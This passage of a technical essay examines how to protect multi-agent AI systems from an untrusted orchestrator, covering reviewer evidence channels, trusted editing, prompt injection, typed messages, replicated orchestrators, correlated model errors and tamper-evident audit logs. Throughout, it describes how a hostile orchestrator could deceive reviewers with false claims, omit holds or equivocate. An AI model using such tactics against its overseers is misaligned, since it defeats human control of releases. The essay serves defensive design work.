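The reviewer's general knowledge affects which mistake it makes. A reviewer that knows that few shops refund money they never received might reject the code by default. This protects the user in the example but also blocks the release at the shop with the generous policy.

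### What the reviewer can find out for itself

The first premise is hard to deny, but a developer can make the other two false by giving the reviewer evidence whose content and selection the orchestrator can't control.

The reviewer can't get independent evidence by questioning the orchestrator. If it asks whether full refunds are really the policy, for example, the answer comes from the same source as the original material. Questions can still help when the orchestrator is merely careless, since it may have misread the request and may correct itself when it looks again. The reviewer can also usefully question the user or the tester, even through the orchestrator, if whoever replies signs the reply and includes a fresh random number from the reviewer. If no reply arrives, the reviewer should withhold its approval.

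The original request would settle the refund question. The harness received the request from the user, so it can give the reviewer an exact copy. The reviewer also needs any later messages from the user, because the user may have changed the policy. If the orchestrator selects which messages the reviewer receives, the reviewer may check the code against an outdated instruction.

The reviewer can also read the code directly from the shared files, as long as its approval includes the hash of what it read.

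Running the code may expose behaviour the reviewer missed while reading it, but the results also depend on the settings and test data. If the orchestrator wrote the settings file that defines the refund policy, a successful test shows only that the code matches that file. The reviewer therefore needs a test machine that the orchestrator can't alter, and settings from the user or the developer.

### A second path compared with a better model

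In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the benefit of a second path for evidence with the benefit of a different model. They ran 100 tasks, such as online shopping and software repair, more than 29,000 times in total, and dropped, delayed or altered messages between the agents. In the basic arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the Flat arrangement, the worker also sends its evidence straight to the deciding agent.

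Under these faults, Flat completed 53.0% of tasks, while the basic arrangement completed 3.3%. In a mixed set of 1,408 faulted cases, switching to Flat fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model fixed only 0.2% to 4.5%. The second path helped only if it already carried the evidence. It raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when the worker's message to the verifier was lost, but by less than one point when the fault came earlier.

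A later chance to look something up had a similar effect. In tasks on an administration website, the worker consulted the site repeatedly. After the researchers removed one of the worker's observations, 82 of 110 runs with a DeepSeek model later obtained a table from the site, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that got no later table failed.

This fits the argument about reviewers, but the comparison somewhat favours the second path. The researchers changed the model throughout the system, not just in the verifier, and none of their three models was among the strongest of 2026. For some tasks, they also counted a correct answer as a failure if the supporting evidence hadn't arrived. The faults imitated accidents, so the percentages don't predict how often a dishonest orchestrator would succeed.

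The verifiers were worst at noticing when parts of a message were missing. Of the failures that followed such messages, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% of failures caused by altered content and none of those caused by evidence that never arrived. In one task on a discussion site, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

Zhou and colleagues then added a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. Together with other protections, the check rescued all 18 runs of the basic arrangement when the corruption affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected the new deliveries. Fetching evidence only after a failed check made two fewer web requests per fault-free run than fetching it every time. But with an untrusted orchestrator, false material may look complete and pass the check.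 The reviewer should therefore always fetch the few items that decide its verdict, such as the user's request.

A model may not act on direct evidence even when it has it. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators often sided with a risky worker after another worker had contradicted it. In the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6% of such cases and the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna in 75.1%. In the Pi harness, the rates were close, at 55.4% for Sol and 53.1% for Luna. A better model can therefore help when the orchestrator has the evidence, though the benefit may depend on the harness.

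### Revising the work instead of judging it

AI-control evaluations have tested trusted editing, in which a trusted model revises an untrusted model's work. The argument about reviewers applies here too, because an editor's changes, like a reviewer's verdict, depend on what it receives.

The editor needs to know the true task. A misinformed reviewer can block good work or approve bad work, but a misinformed editor can also turn good work into bad. Suppose the coder has correctly built the partial refund, but the editor believes the note about goodwill refunds. The editor will then "repair" the code and introduce the refund bug.

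The editor also needs the complete, unaltered work. If it never receives the file that handles cancellations, it can correct everything else and still leave the bug in that file. The harness can prevent this by listing every file changed since the last release and giving the editor direct access to those files.

The user also needs a guarantee that the revised version is what goes live. The editor can sign the hash of the complete revised code, and the release program can refuse any code without this signature. Earlier test results refer to the old hash, so the tester must rerun its tests. Someone other than the editor should also check the edits, since a trusted component can make mistakes.

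An editor can sometimes do better than a reviewer who can only approve or reject. An editor that receives the same material in a safe and an unsafe case will make the same revision in both, but there may be a revision that is acceptable in both. For example, the editor could have the software pass every cancellation to a member of staff instead of calculating the refund automatically. This would work under either refund policy and let the rest of the instalment feature go live, whereas a cautious reviewer would have to block the whole change. The shop's staff would have to spend time handling cancellations, and the approach works only when the editor can separate the doubtful part from the rest.

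### When a trusted model believes or obeys what it reads

In proofs about distributed systems, a correct component follows its program whatever messages it receives. A loyal lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem may have false information, but no message can turn him into a traitor. Likewise, the release program does nothing if it receives a page of prose where it expects a signed "approve". Some ordinary programs have flaws that let a malicious input take control of them, but programmers can repair these flaws and can sometimes prove that a program has none of a given kind.

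Language models have no comparable proof. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's output as F(p ‖ d), where p is the developer's instructions, d is material from elsewhere and ‖ joins the two into a single text. If d contains an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

A trusted model can therefore go wrong in two ways. It may rely on a false statement, just as a correct program may produce a wrong result from false data, or it may follow an instruction it should have ignored. Only the second failure undermines the assumption that trusted components follow their own instructions.

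Agreement theorems take the number of faulty components, t, as given. If the orchestrator's messages lead m trusted models to act against the user, the system behaves as if it had t + m faulty components, and the orchestrator has some control over m. Signatures don't reveal the problem, because a misled reviewer signs its approval with its own key.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts message tampering in traditional systems, which affects the integrity of the protocol, with tampering in agent systems, which changes the meaning of the text and can make a malicious instruction look like a legitimate task. The survey attributes this to the fact that agents usually don't authenticate each other's messages cryptographically. Authentication would expose changes made in transit, but it would not expose a malicious assignment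 written by the orchestrator, because the orchestrator's signature on it would be valid.

### Experiments with altered messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2025) reported that changing only the messages between agents could compromise a whole system. In October 2026, Lun, Kolte and colleagues rebuilt this test in *MIRROR* because the original program wasn't public, so their absolute figures depend partly on their version.

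Researchers altered messages in three agent frameworks and counted how often the change made the final result wrong. In AutoGen, this happened in every task of two programming tests. In CAMEL, the average rates on the same tests were 27.5% and 37.0%. In MetaGPT, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were 100% and 90%.

We can infer little from these rates about how gullible the models were. The next agent received only the altered message and had no original to compare it with. A more sceptical model might have refused to continue, but it couldn't have recovered the original.

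Lun and colleagues also had a separate model judge the messages. This reduced successful attacks to almost zero in AutoGen and CAMEL. The judge blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, but in CAMEL it blocked 10.2% to 44.2% of them, depending on the test. In MetaGPT, it stopped only some of the attacks and used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system.

The paper's own method sends each message over five separate routes, two of which carry only a hash of it, and takes a majority vote. No attack succeeded while fewer than half the routes were dishonest, as the design guarantees. The method could protect the reviewer's notes on their way to the coder, but it assumes an honest sender, so it can't correct what an orchestrator writes itself.

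*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured which channels between agents did the most damage when somebody corrupted their messages. On average, the top 20% of channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. The researchers could partly predict which channels these were from the system's layout and from how much accuracy fell when they removed a channel or blanked its messages. In customer-service tasks, the 10% of channels they ranked highest covered 33.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random choice. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which evidence should get a direct channel first.

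Newer models are much better at ignoring instructions hidden in outside material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, from March 2026, reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

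According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found that no prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind.

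Low success rates can still matter when a reviewer reads hundreds of messages from the same orchestrator. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. A model may also treat messages from its orchestrator as more trustworthy than a web page, so the rates for web content may underestimate the rates for orchestrator messages.

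A reviewer that resists hidden instructions can still be misled by false statements. "The shop gives full refunds", for example, isn't an instruction and doesn't look suspicious. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Even a reviewer that never obeys an injected instruction would still need the user's original request.

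### Messages that can't carry instructions

A developer can regain some of the certainty of ordinary programs by restricting what a message may contain. Jacob and colleagues call these restrictions data types. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't act on it. It can send a second agent, which can act, only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, choices from a developer-approved list, or short lists of these, so the second agent never reads free text written by the first.

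They tested three agents with and without this restriction:

| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed messages | Successful attacks, free text | Successful attacks, typed messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

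The shopping agent needed only two scores from each customer review, one for support of the product and one for relevance. The calendar agent needed a list of time slots. Neither conversion lost much of value. Bug reports were harder to convert. The reading agent chose a bug category and an expected difficulty from fixed lists, and gave the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning agent received only these typed values and a clean copy of the code, and wrote three possible repair plans. A judge that had read the bug report picked a plan by number, and the acting agent worked from that plan and the typed values. The share of bugs fixed fell by about a third, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of explanations in ordinary language.

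The method also takes more work to build and run. The researchers had to do considerable testing to find a suitable format for bug reports, and every system needs at least two agents.

In the payment system, the developer could allow only three fields in the orchestrator's report to the reviewer: whether the tester ran every test, how many tests failed (from 0 to 100), and which of three refund policies applies. That leaves 2 × 101 × 3 = 606 possible reports, so the developer could try every one on the reviewer in advance, which would be impossible with free text.

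But any of these fields may be false. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent deception, and an orchestrator can choose the wrong refund policy from a list as easily as it can describe the wrong one in a sentence. So the harness should fill in the values itself, as with the required fields in the user's report, taking the policy from the user and the test results from the tester.

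### Treating relayed text as data

When information doesn't fit into fixed fields, a developer can label relayed text as data, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or add a detector for such instructions. According to Jacob and colleagues, detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed tests but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. These measures lower the risk but don't guarantee safety.

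A stricter option is to let the acting model handle a text without reading it. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model summarises an untrusted email and stores the summary under a name. The acting model can tell the software to show that summary to the user, but never receives the text itself. This works well if the user only wants to read the summary, but not if the acting model must base a decision on the contents, as the coder must when it repairs a bug.

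Reviewers are easier to protect this way than workers. The orchestrator's job is to give workers instructions, so a worker that treated all its messages as data would do nothing. A reviewer can get its instructions from the developer through the harness and treat everything from the orchestrator as material to check. It can then treat the goodwill policy as a claim to compare with the user's request, and tell the user about a sentence urging quick approval.

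The drawback is that the reviewer also has to question true statements. If the user really did change the refund policy and told only the orchestrator, the release has to wait until the user confirms the change through another channel. The developer should also keep the reviewer's permissions narrow in case it obeys the orchestrator anyway. A misled reviewer that can only sign "approve" or "hold" can still let a bad version through, but it can't rewrite the code or send customers' details to anyone.

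## Running several orchestrators and comparing them

A developer who doesn't trust one orchestrator can run several and compare what they do. Each receives the same signed messages, and a short ordinary program takes an action only if enough of them request it. Engineers call this replication and have long used it to keep services running when individual machines fail.

With three orchestrators, the payment system could work like this:

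1. The user signs the request and the reviewer signs its notes. The harness numbers these messages and delivers all of them to every orchestrator.
2. Each orchestrator works separately and sends the release program a signed command in a fixed form, such as "release" followed by the hash of the code.
3. The release program acts only when it has two identical commands from different orchestrators.

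If at most one of the three orchestrators is hostile, any two identical commands include one from an honest orchestrator, so the hostile one can't cause a release alone. It can't block a release either, because the two honest orchestrators can supply both commands. With up to f hostile orchestrators, the release program must require f + 1 identical commands, and the developer needs 2f + 1 orchestrators so that at least f + 1 are honest.

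If a stalled release does little harm, f + 1 orchestrators are enough. With two, for example, the release program acts only when both agree. A hostile orchestrator can stop every release but can't cause a bad one.

### Why it takes four copies to tolerate one fault

The count of 2f + 1 relies on the harness to number the messages. Without those numbers, one honest orchestrator might handle the reviewer's approval before the hold and another after it, so they would send different commands. If no trusted component sets the order, the copies have to agree on it themselves, and the usual minimum rises to 3f + 1.

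A copy that collects votes on the order can't wait for everyone, because hostile copies may never vote. With N copies, it has to decide after hearing from N − f of them. But the f missing votes may belong to honest copies that are merely slow, so f of the votes it has may be hostile. Any two groups of N − f copies have at least

(N − f) + (N − f) − N = N − 2f

members in common. If all of these common members were hostile, they could tell one group that the hold came last and the other that the approval did. At least one of them must therefore be honest, so N − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives N ≥ 3f + 1. With three copies and one hostile, two groups of two may have only the hostile copy in common. With four copies, two groups of three have two members in common, and at least one is honest.

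Signatures allowed three generals to tolerate a traitor, but only because every message arrived within a known time limit. PBFT, the database method with a replaceable leader, doesn't assume such a limit.

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) shows what happens to PBFT when more copies are hostile than it can tolerate. Two of four copies are hostile, and the two honest ones temporarily can't reach each other. The hostile pair tells one honest copy that request *a* came first and the other that request *b* did. Each honest copy now has three votes out of four, counting its own, so the two commit to different histories even though nobody has forged a signature.

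### A log that nobody can rewrite

The hostile copies in this example succeed by equivocating, so Chun and colleagues give each copy a small trusted log that makes equivocation impossible. A copy can add entries to its log and look them up, but it can't replace one. Sending a vote then takes three steps:

1. The copy puts the hash of its vote into the log slot reserved for that decision.
2. The log signs a statement that this slot contains this hash.
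3. The copy sends the vote with the statement, and recipients ignore any vote that comes without one.

A hostile copy can still vote dishonestly, but it has to send everyone the same vote. Two groups then need only one member in common, even a hostile one, because that member can't support two different orders. The condition becomes N − 2f ≥ 1, or N ≥ 2f + 1, so three copies tolerate one fault and five tolerate two. In tests with a network file system, this version was about 4% slower than ordinary PBFT.

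A simpler version uses the log only for replies to clients. With four copies, it works normally if one is hostile. If two are hostile, the service may stop, but no client accepts a wrong result. Chun and colleagues recommend this version for applications such as banking, where a wrong answer is worse than none, as it is for a release.

Later designs reduced the trusted part to a counter. It signs each outgoing message together with the next number and never uses a number twice. Recipients process a copy's messages in numerical order, so the copy can't send different versions of message 7 to different recipients. The counter has to keep its value through restarts, because if it went back to 6, it would sign a second message 7.

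Where the trusted part can run depends on whether the developer suspects the operator or only the software. Chun and colleagues distinguish a dishonest operator from an honest one whose software has gone wrong. If the operator is dishonest, the log has to be in tamper-resistant hardware or with a separate trusted provider. If the operator is honest, the log can also be a software module that the faulty program can't alter. A developer who runs the payment system and suspects only the orchestrating model is an honest operator in this sense, and can put the log in the harness.

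A trusted log also helps with a single orchestrator. SUNDR's users could detect a hidden update only after comparing what each had seen. If the orchestrator keeps the project's history in a trusted log, the release program can send a fresh random number and ask for a signed statement of the latest entry. The orchestrator then can't omit a hold already in the log. The reviewer should treat its hold as recorded only after receiving the log's signed statement.

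*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses 2f + 1 agents rather than 3f + 1 because it assumes a model's errors are "incorrect but not adversarial". That assumption may be reasonable for accidental errors, but a developer can't make it about an untrusted orchestrator.

### When one cause makes several copies hostile

All these counts take f as given, so a developer with three copies must still estimate how likely it is that two of them are hostile. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2009) observe in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity* that services that run long enough inevitably exceed such fault limits.

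Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that any given model is hostile. This is a measure of doubt about the model, not the share of tasks on which it misbehaves. If three models were independent, the chance that at least two were hostile would be

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If all three orchestrators run on the same model, either all of them are hostile or none is. The chance of a hostile majority is then 5%, the same as with one orchestrator. The extra copies may catch random errors, but they don't protect against a hostile model.

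Three different models may still have something in common, such as training data or a training method. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a common cause makes all of them hostile. For each model's total risk to stay at 5%, its separate risk must be about 1.04%. The chance of a hostile majority is

0.04 + 0.96 × (3 × 0.0104² × 0.9896 + 0.0104³) ≈ 4.0%.

Nearly all of this comes from the common cause, so adding more models barely changes it:

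| Orchestrators | Hostile majority if independent | If all run the same model | If a common cause accounts for 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 5% | 4.0% |

Requiring all three orchestrators to agree doesn't help much either. If they were independent, the chance that all three were hostile would be only about 0.01%, but the common cause would still leave a 4% chance. Even with independent models, there would be a 14% chance that at least one was hostile and could block every release.

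Adding orchestrators can increase the risk. If they have to agree on the order of messages themselves, without trusted logs, four are needed to tolerate one fault. The chance that at least two of four independent models are hostile is 1.4%, about twice the chance with three.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

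The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, and eight versions failed at once in two of them.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one version. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Some of these faults involved versions from both universities. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

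Railways and aircraft makers already relied on separately written programs. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. This is a safe default, but it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program, and they say that running several versions may still help, though less than the independence calculation predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

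The question matters again because models have made it easy to write a program many times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

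Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than expected.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one could also account for part of it. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which.

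A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, and that each model did so consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample had only 46 questions and the overlap wasn't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence on its own.

A developer can measure how much candidate models' errors overlap on past tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model several times on each question and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer. Two models with a low overlap score on software reviews would make a better pair of orchestrators than two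 with a high one.

However, all these studies measure honest mistakes. Two models might misremember the same law because they were trained on the same web pages, without sharing a hostile aim. They might also make different mistakes and still both be hostile because their training methods were similar. Nobody has a record of hostile orchestrators from which to estimate the 4% in the example, so a developer has to guess it.

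### Comparing outputs that don't match

Replication also assumes that honest copies give identical outputs. Ordinary programs can do this, but three honest language models asked to summarise the reviewer's page will write three different paragraphs. Even a single model usually writes a different summary each time, because it chooses its words partly at random.

Rounding can cause similar trouble. In an earlier experiment with the interceptor problem, versions that did the same calculation in a different order got slightly different results and seemed to disagree. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their programmers a comparison function that ignored small differences. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding, so their programs failed in borderline cases.

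For text, ignoring small differences means asking a person or another model whether two passages mean the same thing. Suppose three orchestrators write:

- "The reviewer wants the refund bug fixed before release."
- "The reviewer raised a problem with refunds."
- "The reviewer had a comment about refunds."

A judge comparing three outputs might reasonably say that the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but that the first and third don't match. There is then no clear majority, and the result depends on which pair the harness compares first. The harness can use either of two identical commands, but if two reports match only in meaning, it may give the user the hostile orchestrator's wording.

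The guarantee also becomes a matter of probability. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a false report as equivalent to a true one 2% of the time. A hostile orchestrator's report has two honest reports to match, so the chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%,

if the judge's errors are independent. This is larger than the 0.7% risk that three independent models would have a hostile majority. The judge's error rate on ordinary text may also be too low for text written by a hostile model.

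Developers can avoid most of this by having the orchestrators vote only on outputs with a fixed form, such as a command and a hash. For reports, the harness can combine the outputs instead of choosing between them. Each orchestrator quotes the passages it selects as important from the signed notes, and the harness checks the quotations and shows the user every passage that any orchestrator chose. A hostile orchestrator can add irrelevant passages but can't remove the warning about refunds. Only one honest orchestrator has to quote the warning, so f + 1 copies are enough unless all the honest ones omit it.

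### Experiments with faulty agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents could reach correct answers with six malicious members, apparently far more than the classical limit allows. The agents answered ten school mathematics questions and ten questions about safety judgement, then exchanged answers and revised them. In the first trials, the groups were right on 70% to 90% of the mathematics questions, depending on which agents could communicate with each other, and on 10% to 90% of the safety questions.

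The "malicious" agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo instead of the stronger GPT-4o-mini and had the same instruction to be helpful, so they weren't trying to mislead anyone. On the mathematics questions, the seven agents averaged at least 63% accuracy before exchanging any messages. Even if the strong agent was always right, the six weak ones must have been right more than half the time.

Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to agents with higher confidence. In one version, they estimated confidence from the internal activity of Llama models, and the groups got all ten questions right in every layout. This was a harder test, because only one agent in seven began with the right answer. But a perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and the researchers had picked questions on which the strong model did well and the weak one badly. Only 29% of the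 individual agents finished with the right answer when a weak model was at the centre of a star-shaped (hub-and-spoke) network, compared with all of them when every agent could reach every other.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested confidence weighting against an agent that gave wrong answers and reported complete confidence in them. Each group also had four strong agents and two weak ones, running on the same two GPT models as in the 2025 trials. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the strong agents were initially about 80% accurate, but the group's final answer was right only 35% to 43% of the time.

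In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores the answers it receives instead of relying on other agents' stated confidence. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards a fixed number of the lowest, then revises its answer using all the rest. On the same problems, the groups were right 79% to 80% of the time. The method depends on agents' ability to recognise a good answer, and the researchers tested only one kind of hostile behaviour.

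They also ran four honest agents on GPT-5.6-sol alongside three hostile ones, using problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament. The majority of the honest agents ended up right on 10% of the problems with confidence weighting and on 93% with the new method. All four honest agents had started with the right answer to every problem, so discussion only made the result worse. A plain program that counted the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%.

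*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes another design, which has no leader. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score every answer. The software combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. The workers ran on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, and most of the evaluators ran on stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Faulty workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers, while faulty evaluators gave these answers full marks and honest answers none.

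On 100 multiple-choice questions, this design got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on a leader's answer. The researchers simulated those two methods by assuming the leader's answer had a particular rank among the workers' answers, so the comparison is only rough.

In a separate test on one question, the result stayed correct when eight honest evaluators worked alongside up to six faulty ones. With seven faulty evaluators, the software chose a faulty worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators' scores for the same answer varied widely, which weakened the median. They also gave one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0, higher than two of the correct answers received, which illustrates how much harder it is to judge text than to match it.

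Groups of models can struggle to agree even when nothing depends on the answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a number between 0 and 50, and asked the group to agree on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. All the agents were honest, but the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

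The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. The hostile agents tried to prevent agreement, but each had to send the same message to everyone. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate, mostly because the groups ran out of time. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number, so the attacks harmed liveness more than integrity.

A short program can do much better at this task. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a small Llama 3.2 model, and added hostile agents that pushed the numbers towards the extremes. A classical method can guarantee agreement with two hostile agents present, but the models agreed in only one of ten runs at the standard setting. When ordinary code removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the agents agreed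 in all ten runs. The filter also worked when it assumed six hostile agents but fewer were present, which is useful because a developer rarely knows the exact number. The models were small, but the result supports leaving the counting and comparing to plain code.

### Why correct sums don't overturn the classical limit

Under the 3f + 1 rule, seven copies can tolerate at most two hostile ones, yet groups in these experiments got correct answers with three or even six faulty members. The filter that Anand and Pappas tested also kept working when more than a third of the agents were hostile. They point out that this is consistent with the theory. The classical limit means that some adversary can defeat any given method when too few copies are honest. Other adversaries may fail, so an experiment with one kind of hostile behaviour can't rule out that a stronger kind would succeed.

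Arithmetic is also an easier problem than the one the limit describes. A loyal lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages. A capable agent with a mathematics question can calculate the answer without any messages, and can reject a wrong answer however many other agents support it.

An orchestrator can check some facts itself but can learn others only from messages. For example, any orchestrator with access to the code and a sound test machine can run the tests to see whether they pass. But it can learn only from a message that the reviewer withdrew an approval this afternoon, so the developer needs the full number of copies for decisions that depend on the withdrawal.

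## Records, audits and stopping the system

Suppose the payment software goes live with the refund bug despite these precautions. The reviewer's records contain a hold, the release program acted as if there had been none, and the orchestrator reports that the reviewer sent the hold late. The user needs to know which of the three is at fault before running the system again. The user can work this out from the records if every component keeps its own and none can secretly rewrite them. The user also needs a way to stop the system, because records alone won't keep it from paying out wrong refunds.

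### How PeerReview finds the culprit

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, described a general method for tracing faults in networks whose members don't trust each other. Each member, or node, has a few witnesses, which are other nodes that audit it. If the payment team used PeerReview, a hold from the reviewer to the orchestrator would leave a trail as follows:

1. The reviewer adds an entry to its own log, recording the message and the recipient.
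2. It computes a hash that covers the new entry and the previous hash, and signs it. This signed commitment binds the reviewer to the entry and to everything before it.
3. It sends the hold together with the commitment.
4. The orchestrator adds a "received" entry that contains the reviewer's commitment, and returns a receipt with a signed commitment to its own log.
5. Each node forwards the commitments it has received to the witnesses of the node that signed them.
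6. From time to time, a witness asks a node for all the log entries between the oldest and newest commitments it has, and checks that they form a single chain that matches every commitment in between.
7. The witness starts its own copy of the node's program from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones.

The log is a hash chain like SUNDR's, except that each hash also covers the entry's number and its type ("sent" or "received"). A node that deletes or changes an old entry can no longer produce a log that matches the commitments it has signed. The same is true of a node that keeps one log for the reviewer and another for the release program, because the witnesses collect commitments from both.

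A node counts as "exposed" if its chain is broken or a replay gives different outputs, because anyone can check this proof. A node that doesn't answer is only "suspected", because an honest node with a slow connection looks the same. It can clear itself at any time by answering. Until it does, honest nodes can refuse to deal with it.

PeerReview guarantees that if an honest node observes the effects of a fault, the witnesses eventually link the fault to a faulty node. That node may be an accomplice that passed on the results rather than the node that started the fault. Honest nodes are never exposed as faulty, and any suspicion of them eventually ends.

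Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on an email service whose users store each other's messages. Three faulty nodes denied having an object that each was supposed to store. The witnesses exposed them after their first false answer, and the service restored the object from its archive. On a file server, the signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds per request. With two witnesses per server, auditing cut the number of requests each server could handle to about a third, though the servers could run at almost full speed in short bursts by postponing the audits.

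### Why both ends should keep a log

If the orchestrator kept the only log, it could leave out the hold and the log would still look complete. When the reviewer and the release program also keep logs, an auditor can compare all three.

| Reviewer's log | Release program's log | What the auditor can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold sent, with the orchestrator's signed receipt | No hold received | The orchestrator had the hold but the release program never got it |
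| Hold sent, no receipt | No hold received | The orchestrator is under suspicion, but there is no proof |
| Hold sent, with the orchestrator's signed receipt | Hold received before the release | The release program ignored the hold |
| No hold sent | Hold received, with the reviewer's valid commitment | The reviewer removed an entry from its log |

PeerReview requires a sender that gets no receipt to report this to the recipient's witnesses. If the orchestrator had the hold but the release program didn't, and the orchestrator made no such report, it broke the protocol even if it tried to deliver the note and failed.

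The signed receipts also protect the release program. If the orchestrator claims that it delivered the hold on time, it has to produce the release program's receipt, which it can't forge. It also can't invent an approval from the reviewer, because a "received" entry is valid only if it contains the sender's commitment.

PeerReview assumes that messages between honest nodes eventually arrive. On a pure hub they may not arrive, because the untrusted orchestrator carries every message, including the commitments and logs. The auditors therefore need a separate path to the other components, through the harness or a direct channel. This path can be slow, because an audit can wait for hours.

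### Whether language models meet the conditions

PeerReview has three main conditions. Nodes must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. They must be able to sign messages, and an honest node must regularly check each of them.

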